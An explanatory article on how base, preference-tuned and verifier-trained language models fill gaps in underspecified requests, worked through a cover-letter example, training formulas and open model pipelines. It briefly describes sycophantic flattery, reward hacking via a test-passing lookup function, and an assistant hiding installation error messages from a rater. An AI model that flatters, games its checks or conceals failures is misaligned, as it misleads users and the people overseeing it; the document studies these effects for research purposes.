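# How base, preference-tuned and reasoning-trained language models fill gaps in underspecified requests

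## Underspecified requests and the three kinds of model

An underspecified request omits something needed to choose between several valid but different responses. Most everyday requests are underspecified. Someone who asks a colleague to book a table for Friday has not given the number of people, the time or the price, so the colleague fills in these details from what they know of the person and the occasion. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly have to fill similar gaps. They may stick to the stated words, produce whatever is likely to please, or work out what the person probably wanted. Developers train these models in stages, and each stage could encourage a different one of these habits. No published study appears to have run one set of underspecified requests through models from every stage and scored all three habits, so the evidence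 has to come from studies that each cover only some of the stages or habits.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. In their example, a developer gives a travel assistant instructions about the task, the tone, unclear preferences and avoiding bookings, and a user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The instructions don't mention visas or the weather. An itinerary complies with them whether or not it includes a visa reminder, but a traveller who gets no reminder may be refused entry. Every request omits something, and Yang and colleagues allow that a developer may not care how the itinerary treats a given point. An omission counts as underspecification only if the person would care how the model handled it, and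 an outside observer cannot always tell whether they would.

Gap-filling is what a model does about the omission. It can silently choose one reading, or choose one and state the assumption so that the person can correct it. It can also cover several readings in one answer, ask a question, or say that it lacks the information to answer. Researchers often group asking and declining as abstention, meaning any reply that gives no definite answer. Choosing silently causes no trouble when the choice is right, but a wrong choice is hard to notice. Asking adds a turn for the person every time, including the many times when the obvious reading was correct.

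### "Shorten this cover letter"

An invented example helps distinguish the three habits. A woman is applying for an archivist's job at a museum. Early in a conversation with an assistant, she pastes the job advertisement, which limits the cover letter to 300 words and stresses experience with digitisation. Later she pastes her 520-word draft and types, "Shorten this cover letter."

One assistant deletes a sentence and a few adverbs and returns 495 words. The letter is shorter, as she asked, but it is of no use to her. This is literalism, which means satisfying only the stated words or checks, even when the person plainly wanted more.

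Another assistant first tells her the letter is already outstanding. It then trims the draft to 450 words, replaces plain verbs with grander ones, and keeps the long story about rescuing papers from a flooded basement because she is evidently proud of it. She may well enjoy the result. The assistant has filled the gap in her request with whatever a rater or user is likely to praise or agree with. This is usually called sycophancy when the flattery or agreement comes at the expense of accuracy or usefulness, as it does here.

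A third assistant returns 290 words, keeps the digitisation project, leaves out the flood, and adds a line explaining that it cut the text to fit the museum's limit. It has acted on inferred intent, which is what this person most probably meant, given the context.

These habits do not match one-to-one with the ways of responding listed above. If she had not pasted the advertisement, an assistant guided by her intent might have asked how long the letter may be. An assistant guided by approval might have asked too, if raters like to be consulted. Approval and intent usually agree, since most people are pleased to get what they meant. An experimenter can tell which one a model is following only when the two call for different responses, as they do with the flood story, which she would like to keep but would do better without.

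### The stages of training

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

L = −Σᵢ δᵢ log p_θ(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎)

where tᵢ is the i-th token, t₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it, and for a base model δᵢ is 1 throughout. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. It contains no term for whether anybody got what they wanted.

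Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests paired with example answers. The formula is the same, except that δᵢ is now 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the request, as in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024). An SFT example for the cover letter would consist of the request, the draft and one finished short letter, so whoever wrote it has already filled the gap.

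In preference tuning, the developer collects comparisons in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

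Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program called a verifier. Lambert contrasts the two ways of scoring in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct form, so a reward model has to estimate its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. By contrast, the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, so a few lines of code can extract the final number from an answer and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the verifier runs tests. Lambert's tests for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers check that inputs 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. A function that only looked up those three values would also pass, which would be reward hacking, or earning the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

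In a common version of the method, the model samples several answers to one problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are correct, or none is, the model learns nothing from that problem.

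### Two open pipelines

The large commercial developers publish little about how they carry out these stages. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, so its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models are the standard case, even though both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. They are especially useful for their checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage. Checkpoints that descend from one base model form a lineage, and a researcher can give each one the same request.

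In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes and introduced the name RLVR. For SFT they used about 939,000 prompts, including 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For DPO they had a language model judge answers from the SFT checkpoint against answers from other models. They then applied RLVR to mathematics and to instructions with a condition that a program can check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs.

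Scores for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, give some idea of what each stage contributes. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model picks the better of two answers, the SFT checkpoint wins 12.4% of the time, the DPO checkpoint 33.5% and the final one 34.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the same checkpoints score 76.2, 84.3 and 87.6. Preference tuning accounts for nearly all of the gain after SFT on AlpacaEval 2, which is itself scored by a judge's preferences, but neither benchmark measures how a model fills gaps in a request.

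Lambert and colleagues included almost 11,000 prompts from a noncompliance collection in the SFT data, to teach the model when not to simply do as asked. So if a finished model declines a request or asks for more information, it may have learned to do so from demonstrations in this data, not from preference tuning or RLVR.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the same order of stages, trained their own base models and split the later training into three branches. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter models.

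| Branch | Starting point | SFT | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Base model | About 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning | About 200,000, strong model against weak model | Programs for mathematics, code and stated constraints; a model judge for chat |
| Instruct | Think, after its SFT | About 2.2 million direct answers, including tool use | About 260,000, partly judged by GPT models | The same kinds of reward, with easier mathematics and code |
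| RL-Zero | Base model | None | None | Mathematics, code, stated constraints or chat, singly or mixed |

Think models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models, meant for everyday use, answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so they come closest to showing the effect of a verifier alone. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) covers all three branches and lists 13 checkpoints at this size: one base, three Think, three Instruct and six RL-Zero.

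The Think and Instruct branches differ in their training data, so a result about "DPO" from one need not hold for the other. For the Think branch, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs without having anyone judge the answers. They took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, on the assumption that the larger model is better overall. They describe the aim as a gain in capability, and it is a stretch to call such a preference approval. The Instruct branch adds pairs that GPT models judged. Because judges tend to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write them, the developers also dropped chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The Instruct SFT data also include some direct training on gaps, in simulated tool-use conversations where the model refuses a request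 because the information is inadequate.

### Obstacles to a fair comparison

If a researcher gives a base model the request "Shorten this cover letter" followed by a draft, the model continues the document. It may add a second exercise, as on a worksheet, or advice from invented forum users, or more cover letter. An and colleagues had people rate answers to 805 instructions, and the raters found only about 5% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B model's replies acceptable. The researchers then trained the same model on 1,000 answers without showing it the requests, and raters found about 87% of its replies acceptable. This suggests that the untuned model mostly failed to produce an answer at all, which shouldn't be counted as a failure to fill gaps.

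Researchers usually address this by framing the request. They write "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it, or use a prompt such as URIAL, which puts a short description of a helpful assistant and a few sample exchanges before the request. This works, but if none of the sample answers asks a question back, the base model is unlikely to ask one either. Its apparent tendency to guess without asking is then partly a result of how the samples were written.

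Frames can also fail in more mundane ways. When Ettinger and colleagues added the special markers that chat software places around each turn to a base model's late training data, the model emitted those markers in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. They also found that plain prompts worked much better for RL-Zero than templates made for finished assistants. Giving every checkpoint the same chat template therefore makes a comparison consistent but unfair to the base model.

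The phrase "reasoning model" covers models with several training histories. Lambert writes that models with heavy RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF, and nearly all of them have had SFT. Ettinger and colleagues write that most recent efforts to build capability-oriented thinking models left out preference tuning. Both can be true, because the efforts Ettinger and colleagues cite are open research projects aimed at benchmarks, while a company that releases an assistant to the public also wants it to be pleasant. If a product's developer has not published the training recipe, it is safer to assume that it included all these stages. If such a model flatters the applicant or trims one sentence from her letter, the label "reasoning model" is not enough to tell which stage is responsible.

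The reinforcement learning stage also doesn't always rely solely on verifiable rewards. In Olmo 3 Think, about a fifth of the prompts at that stage are general chat, and a language model scores the answers between 0 and 1. The share is nearly three tenths for Instruct. RL-Zero also has a chat variant with prompts from the same pool, so only its mathematics, code and stated-constraint versions isolate the effect of a reward computed by a program. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Think variant that went from SFT to RLVR with no preference stage between, which is the right design for separating the effects of those two stages. They scored it mostly on examinations, puzzles, code and checkable instructions, and also on AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better answer, but none of these tests measures gap-filling.

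Distilled reasoning models can be mistaken for models trained with RLVR. A distilled model learns by SFT on reasoning written by another model, usually a larger one that has had a lot of RLVR. It also writes long chains of thought and looks much the same from the outside, but it may never have been rewarded by a verifier. Two well-known open projects, OpenThoughts3 and s1, used only SFT, according to Ettinger and colleagues. If a distilled model never asks for missing information, it may have learned this from its teacher model, which may have learned it from RLVR, preference tuning or the demonstrations it was trained on.

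Olmo 3 has the same problem. The Think branch's SFT examples come largely from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so the Think SFT checkpoint is already a distilled reasoning model before any RLVR. The Instruct branch starts from that checkpoint. An experimenter who uses Instruct as the plain preference-tuned model and Think as the reasoning-trained one is therefore comparing two models built from the same distilled checkpoint.

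### What a base model has already read

Recent base models may have been trained on chatbot output, which would make them less suitable as a starting point for comparing the three kinds of model. The Olmo 3 documentation makes it possible to check this for one model. Most of its training text comes from web pages collected up to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the text very probably includes some chatbot output. The developers chose which pages to keep with a quality filter whose positive training examples included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. Pages that read like a good assistant's answer were presumably more likely to be kept, and the highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times.

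The clearest evidence comes from midtraining, a second stage of next-token training that follows the main run and uses 100 billion selected tokens. According to the published breakdown, about 6% of those tokens are instruction data and a little over 8% are written-out reasoning from other models. One source, the Tülu 3 SFT collection, contributes roughly 1.1 billion tokens. The developers included the instruction and reasoning data to prepare for the later stages, and a trial mix without it did worse on every group of base-model benchmarks.

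Olmo 3 Base is therefore a base model in its training objective, but its training data included roughly a million assistant examples. If it answers the cover-letter request sensibly inside a question-and-answer frame, it may have learned to do so from those examples or from ordinary web text. The change from base to SFT will also look smaller than it would if the base model had not seen them. The same problem affects RL-Zero, which starts from this base model. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on two early midtrained models, and the one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer, more involved solutions. What reinforcement learning with a verifier brings out therefore depends on what the base model has already learned. Outsiders cannot check whether Llama 3.1, the starting point of Tülu 3, was trained on similar examples, because Meta has not released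 the training data.

### Understanding what someone meant and acting on it

A model can fail the archivist in two ways. It may not connect her request with the 300-word limit earlier in the conversation, or it may connect them and still return 495 words. A researcher can distinguish the two by asking the model what length she probably needs. If it answers "under 300 words", the model can infer the limit but did not apply it.

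The base models in An and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case of the same split. They lacked practice in answering requests. Training on answers alone could not have taught them how to read a request, so that ability must have come largely from pretraining. There is also separate evidence that pretrained models can already infer intent to some degree.

Yang and colleagues also found that models meet many unstated requirements, but a fixed habit, applied regardless of context, would be enough to meet some of them. A model that cuts every cover letter to 290 words will suit the archivist but fail the next applicant, whose employer wants two full pages. Testing the model with the same request of seven words or fewer for both applicants, each time below a different job advertisement, would expose the habit, because only a model that uses the context will change its answer.

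## What each training objective rewards when a request leaves something out

Each training stage has an objective that fits on one line, so a researcher can work out how it should affect a model's response to an incomplete request before running any experiment. The derivations below assume unlimited training data and a model flexible enough to optimize the objective fully. Real training falls well short of that, so the results predict only the direction of an effect. For preference tuning and RLVR, they also depend heavily on assumptions about what the raters or the verifier reward.

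### Next-token prediction

Let x be the request together with everything before it, y a reply, and z a reading of the request, meaning a full account of what its writer was after. A model that has matched its training text exactly gives each reply the probability

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the share of texts beginning with x in which the writer meant z. The second is the share of those texts that continue with y.

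*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula, with an integral in place of the sum, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples. Xie and colleagues propose that each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a Wikipedia biography, which a model has to infer to predict the next words well. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples favour the concept that pairs names with nationalities. Xie and colleagues prove that, for text from a simple statistical source, the model predicts correctly given enough examples, provided the concepts differ enough to tell apart. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives the version with a sum by also assuming that the earlier text adds nothing about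 the next token once the concept is known.

The archivist's request to shorten her cover letter can be treated the same way, with invented numbers. Suppose that in 60% of texts with this request any cut will do, and that in the other 40% the letter has to suit a particular job. In the first group, 80% of replies are a plain cut and 20% are a question. In the second, 5% are a plain cut, 75% are a cut tailored to the job and 20% are a question. The mixture is then 50% plain cuts, 30% tailored cuts and 20% questions, so ten samples from the model would contain about five, three and two of these respectively. Each sample follows only one reading of the request, so the variation is visible only across samples.

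Context changes each reading's share without any training. If she added that the museum is strict about its requirements, and this raised the second reading's share from 0.4 to 0.8, the same arithmetic would give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

Next-token prediction rewards inferring intent only as a means of predicting text. The model learns to weight possible readings of a request by what the people who wrote the training data would likely have meant, and the user may be unlike them. A rare reading gets a low weight even if it is the one the user intended, unless the context points to it. The model also learns to ask questions as often as people did in similar exchanges, whether or not asking would have helped. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but replaces these writers with the people who wrote the example answers, so a model trained on demonstrations that never ask a question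 should rarely ask one.

### Preference tuning

A reward model needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, give as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Only the difference in reward between two replies affects the choice. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores half a point higher wins 62%.

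The developer then looks for the policy π, meaning the model's distribution over replies, that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, usually the SFT checkpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's replies, and β sets the price of moving away. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

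where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the last equation for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as an update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence. DPO aims at the same optimum. Its loss uses the same expression for r, and Z(x) cancels when two replies to one request are compared, as Liu and colleagues show. The predictions below therefore apply to both methods.

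Preference tuning's effect on how a model handles an incomplete request depends on how raters score the replies. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It found more than 23% severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer is difficult without the missing facts. It notes that raters, like the model, may not be able to infer the user's goal.

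Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part of what matters. In their main example the rater cannot see that an assistant hid the error messages from a failed installation. The rater scores what is visible by its expected value under a belief about the rest, and training then maximises how good the result looks under that belief. The same algebra works when the hidden part is the user's purpose. The reward becomes

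r(x, y) = Σ_z B(z | x) u(y, z)

where B is the rater's belief about the purpose and u is how useful the reply would be for that purpose.

Suppose a rater compares a pleasant 450-word version of the letter with a 290-word version. If the employer has no word limit, the long version is worth 1 and the short one 0.6. If there is a 300-word limit, the long version is worth 0 and the short one 1. A rater who puts the chance of a limit at b scores the long letter 1 − b and the short one 0.6 + 0.4b, so the short letter wins only if b is above about 0.29. Now suppose the job advertisement states the limit, but the rater skipped it and puts b at 0.2. The long letter then scores 0.8 and the short one 0.68, so a conscientious rater with no taste for flattery still rewards a plausible guess that would make the application fail. A rater who read the advertisement would give the long letter 0 and the short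 one 1.

A rater's approval matches the user's intent if the rater judges replies by how useful they are to the user and is right about what people who send such requests want. Even then, the model learns the best guess for the average sender. It learns to follow a particular sender's intent only if the context reveals that intent and the rater has taken the context into account.

Even when users rate replies to their own requests, and so know what they wanted, the reward model sees only the request and the replies, and it has to merge the judgements of people with different purposes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to a reply's average chance of beating the alternatives. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant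 for low-income students because most of the raters are well off and find the information slightly tiresome. In the cover-letter example, suppose 30% of senders face a word limit that they did not mention. The short letter is better on average, at 0.72 against 0.70, but the learned reward favours the long one because 70% of senders choose it. The ranking does match average usefulness if hidden purposes shift the value of every reply in the same random way, but a word limit ruins one letter and improves the other.

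Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward becomes more sycophantic when users rate replies to their own requests, because a user who wrote a mistaken belief into a request will tend to prefer replies that share it. An independent rater is less likely to share the mistake but knows less about the purpose of the request. If the conjecture is right, a developer who wants raters to understand intent has to accept more bias towards agreement.

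Shapira and colleagues also show that tuning makes a behaviour that a reply either shows or does not more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β), taken over the reference model's replies, is higher for the replies that show it. They trace a reward for agreement back to the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. They then wrote mistaken beliefs into factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and on those questions training would push the model towards agreeing with the mistake.

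Clarifying questions are also hard to rate because they help only once the user replies. Herlihy and colleagues note that a rater who judges a single turn may find even a wrong answer more helpful than a question. In the earlier example, where 30% of senders face a limit, the best guess scores 0.72 on average. Asking first would lead to the right letter every time, so it scores 1 minus a penalty for the extra turn, and is better whenever that penalty is below 0.28. A single-turn rating leaves out this whole benefit. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) corrects for this by simulating the user's reply and rating the question by the answer that follows. Preference tuning can therefore encourage clarifying questions, provided the raters see how the conversation turns out.

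### Rewards from a verifier

A copying error might remove the distance from a training problem about when a train arrives, leaving only its departure time, 9:00, and its speed, 80 km/h. The answer key would still be 11:00, calculated from the original distance of 160 km. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, including a question about the distance. If the model's best guess matches the key with probability p, the average reward is p for guessing and 0 for asking, so guessing is rewarded more if it has any chance of success, even one in a hundred.

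In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove the general version, that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. They set aside cases where the user's meaning is hidden, such as a question about "phones" where the user meant landlines, so applying the result to underspecified requests is an extension. It works here because the answer key determines which reading counts as correct. They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose between training recipes by those scores further encourage guessing.

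Suppose that one of eight sampled responses to the train problem matches the reference answer by luck. That response gets an advantage of +0.875, while each wrong time and each clarifying question gets −0.125, so training discourages asking as much as answering wrongly.

Suppose the verifier instead pays an amount a for abstaining. Abstaining is then better when a > p, so the reward has to exceed the chance that the best guess is right. For the train problem, with p at perhaps 0.1, anything above 0.1 is enough. If wrong answers also cost k points, guessing earns p − k(1 − p), and abstaining wins when

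a > p − k(1 − p)

A penalty for wrong answers can have the same effect as a reward for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at τ. Both schemes are equivalent to giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a for abstaining. Subtracting a from each of those rewards gives 1 − a, −a and 0, and dividing by 1 − a then gives Kalai and colleagues' version. Neither step changes which response is best.

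A fixed reward for abstaining can also discourage a model from trying difficult problems that do have an answer, because p is low for those too. A model that solves a type of problem 20% of the time and gets 0.3 for abstaining does better to stop trying, and then it has no successes to learn from. Developers who know which problems lack information can reward abstaining on those alone. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) does this, and *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards naming what is missing. If q is the model's estimate of the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p is now its chance of success on an answerable one, the expected reward is q for abstaining and (1 − q)p for guessing. With p at 0.8, abstaining is better once q passes 0.44.

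Training with a verifier can still reward questions. If a simulated user supplied the distance and the program then checked the final answer, a model that asked would earn an average score equal to its success rate after the reply, which is higher than p. The prediction that RLVR discourages asking therefore applies to training in which a question ends the exchange with a score of 0.

Verifiers also affect the model's replies when it does try to answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derives the optimum for the common group-based method with 0/1 rewards and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This optimum has the same form as the one for preference tuning, with weights that depend on the current success rate. Over repeated rounds, the success rate settles above the reference model's. The probabilities of all passing replies rise by the same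 factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference model's distribution conditioned, by Bayes' rule, on the reply passing.

If a verifier checks only a letter's word count, training should not change the relative odds of two versions that both pass, even if only one suits the job. The model therefore learns neither to serve the unstated wish nor to ignore it. It should become more literal only where serving that wish makes a reply less likely to pass. That can easily happen, since tailoring a letter takes words and the verifier only counts them.

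### The cover letter in numbers

The two kinds of reward can be compared on the archivist's request. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model has only three possible replies: a plain cut that removes sentences from the end of the letter, a slightly longer version tailored to the job that keeps her digitisation work, and a question about length. The base model gives these replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the mixture above. It also serves as the reference model, with β set to 0.5.

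Suppose preference rewards are 0.5 for the plain cut, 1 for the tailored cut and 0 for the question. With β = 0.5, multiplying each base probability by exp(r/β) gives 0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.20. Dividing by their total, 3.78, gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

For RLVR, the program checks each reply against a word limit that varies each time. The plain cut passes 90% of the time, the tailored cut passes 60% of the time, and the question never passes. With these pass rates as average rewards, the same calculation gives 0.72, 0.24 and 0.05. The remaining rows of the table show the results for different rewards or for both stages applied in turn.

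| Training | Rewards: plain, tailored, question | Plain cut | Tailored cut | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Preference tuning | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Preference tuning, raters value the question | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Word-count verifier | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Verifier that also requires the digitisation work | 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
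| Preference tuning, then word-count verifier | Second row, then fourth | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Preference tuning appears to serve her intent, and RLVR appears to produce literalism, only because of the rewards assumed here. If raters valued the question as highly as the tailored cut, preference tuning would make the model ask more often than the base model does. If the program also checked that the digitisation work was still there, the plain cut would always fail, and RLVR would favour the tailored cut about as strongly as preference tuning did. Under the formula, training favours whatever the reward scores highly, so the results of studies of these stages depend partly on the particular raters and verifiers used.

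Small preferences can have large effects. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that raters choose the tailored cut over the question only 73% of the time, yet the question falls from 20% of replies to 5%. A weaker penalty would strengthen the effect, and at a β of 0.1 the word-count verifier would raise the plain cut to 97%. The last row shows the result of both kinds of training, which commercial assistants usually go through. Neither stage rewards the question, so its share falls in each, to about 1%.

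The example treats each label as one fixed text. "Plain cut" and "tailored cut" could instead each cover many letters, with each letter either always passing or always failing. If 90% of the plain cuts and 60% of the tailored cuts passed, the group rule from Shapira and colleagues would apply, and the verifier's result would be 0.67, 0.29 and 0.04, much the same as in the example.

### Competing predictions

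The objectives are consistent with several conflicting predictions about real models. For preference tuning, the predictions depend on what the ratings teach. If raters mostly understand what requests are for, the tuned model should infer intent better than its SFT predecessor, even when the right answer is unwelcome, so it would cut the archivist's flood story. If ratings mostly reflect what pleases raters, the tuned model should improve only when the intended answer is also the pleasing one, and it should get worse when they differ.

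RLVR might make models more literal. Its problems normally state everything they require, and the verifier doesn't reward a model for noticing an unstated wish or doubting that an answer exists. If RLVR has this effect, a model should ask fewer questions after training, make more silent assumptions, and neglect whatever the checks don't cover, especially if the checks were narrow. But RLVR also teaches models to write long chains of reasoning, which give them more chance to notice details such as a 300-word limit set earlier in the conversation. If working out exactly what a problem requires raises the pass rate, training will reinforce the habit, which could carry over to everyday requests.

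Lambert gives an example of such reasoning, comparing how two DeepSeek models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, respond to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. R1 begins its reasoning by restating what the user wants and reminds itself to keep the poem concise, but then writes 14 lines. V3, which answers directly, writes eight. One poem is weak evidence. Both predictions about RLVR could be true of the same model, because the verifier scores only the answer, so the model could identify the missing fact in its reasoning and still guess in its answer. Giving one checkpoint the same requests with and without reasoning would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the reward.

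Post-training may teach little and mainly select among replies that the base model could already produce. The penalised optimum is consistent with this, because it multiplies existing probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.5, no reply can gain more than a factor of e², about 7.4, relative to another, so a reply that starts at one in a thousand stays below one in a hundred. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which makes it hard to distinguish selecting a reply from creating it. Training also cannot reward a reply that the model never samples, and a reply with a 1% chance turns up in only about 8% of groups of eight.

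Most of the evidence in this debate comes from reasoning problems with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares token probabilities before and after RLVR and finds that training mainly reorders tokens that were already plausible, which it calls "selection rather than invention". *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors much the same. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training on a limited number of samples can remove the rare correct answers to problems that a base model solves only occasionally. Training could remove an unusual but correct reading of a request in the same way.

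By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving separate steps can produce chains of reasoning that were absent before. If a task takes five steps and training raises the success rate of each from 50% to 90%, the success rate for the whole task rises from 3% to 59%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RLVR can go beyond the base model if the training problems are chosen by their difficulty for that model.

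None of these studies measures gap-filling, but it offers a way to test the selection view. If post-training only selects among responses the base model can already produce, a hundred samples from a suitably prompted base model should include the tailored letter and the sensible question, and later checkpoints should differ only in how often they produce them. Requests whose intended reading never appears in those samples, but appears regularly after post-training, would count against this view.

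## Inferred intent and the range of readings at successive checkpoints

Researchers can give successive checkpoints the same requests, repeating each one many times, to measure how well each checkpoint infers what a person meant and how much its answers vary. In the open lineages tested so far, later checkpoints usually explain a speaker's intent better and give more uniform answers. This uniformity could mean that a model has become more certain of what people want, or that it gives the same response regardless of what they want.

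### Working out an unstated rule

AmbiBench, a benchmark from the GPT-3 period, tests whether a model can work out which of two possible tasks someone has in mind. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave models and people sentences to label X or Y according to one feature, but each sentence also had a second feature that could explain the label equally well. If "The hawk is in the canyon" is X and "The director is in the museum" is Y, the rule could concern animals or outdoor places. "The hiker is in the meadow" would be Y under the first rule and X under the second. The benchmark has six tasks, one for each feature in three pairs: subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor), type of leader (religious or secular) and pronoun ("he" or "she"), and the presence of a name and of negation.

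Tamkin and colleagues showed models two labelled sentences that fit two possible rules, then asked them to label a third sentence for which the rules gave different answers. An instruction either named the relevant feature or replaced it with "[category withheld]". The models received 720 prompts of each kind, and 84 paid participants saw one prompt each. With the feature withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, which is chance. With the feature named, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback data, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci without that training and three smaller models with it. The researchers concluded that a model needs both scale and human feedback data to approach human accuracy. Because naming the feature settles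 what the examples leave open, the experiment measures whether a model uses information it already has.

Correct answers can come from a default that happens to match the intended rule. On the negation task, people got every item right even when the feature was withheld, perhaps because negation stands out to them. They had no information about the intended rule, so they must have relied on such a default. The same default would give wrong labels whenever the rule concerned names.

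In another experiment, people and models labelled 20 sentences and saw the correct label after each one, which gradually revealed the rule. Text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 participants. But curie and Jurassic-1 Jumbo did as well as the participants without training on human feedback data, and curie did worse when trained on such data. The conclusion that scale and human feedback are both necessary therefore holds only for the experiment with instructions.

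These results also don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because OpenAI's human feedback data included demonstrations and highly rated model outputs. Tamkin and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning could be enough. They trained davinci on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it matched text-davinci-002. Training on similar examples in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. For this skill, ambiguity in the training data mattered more than human rankings of answers.

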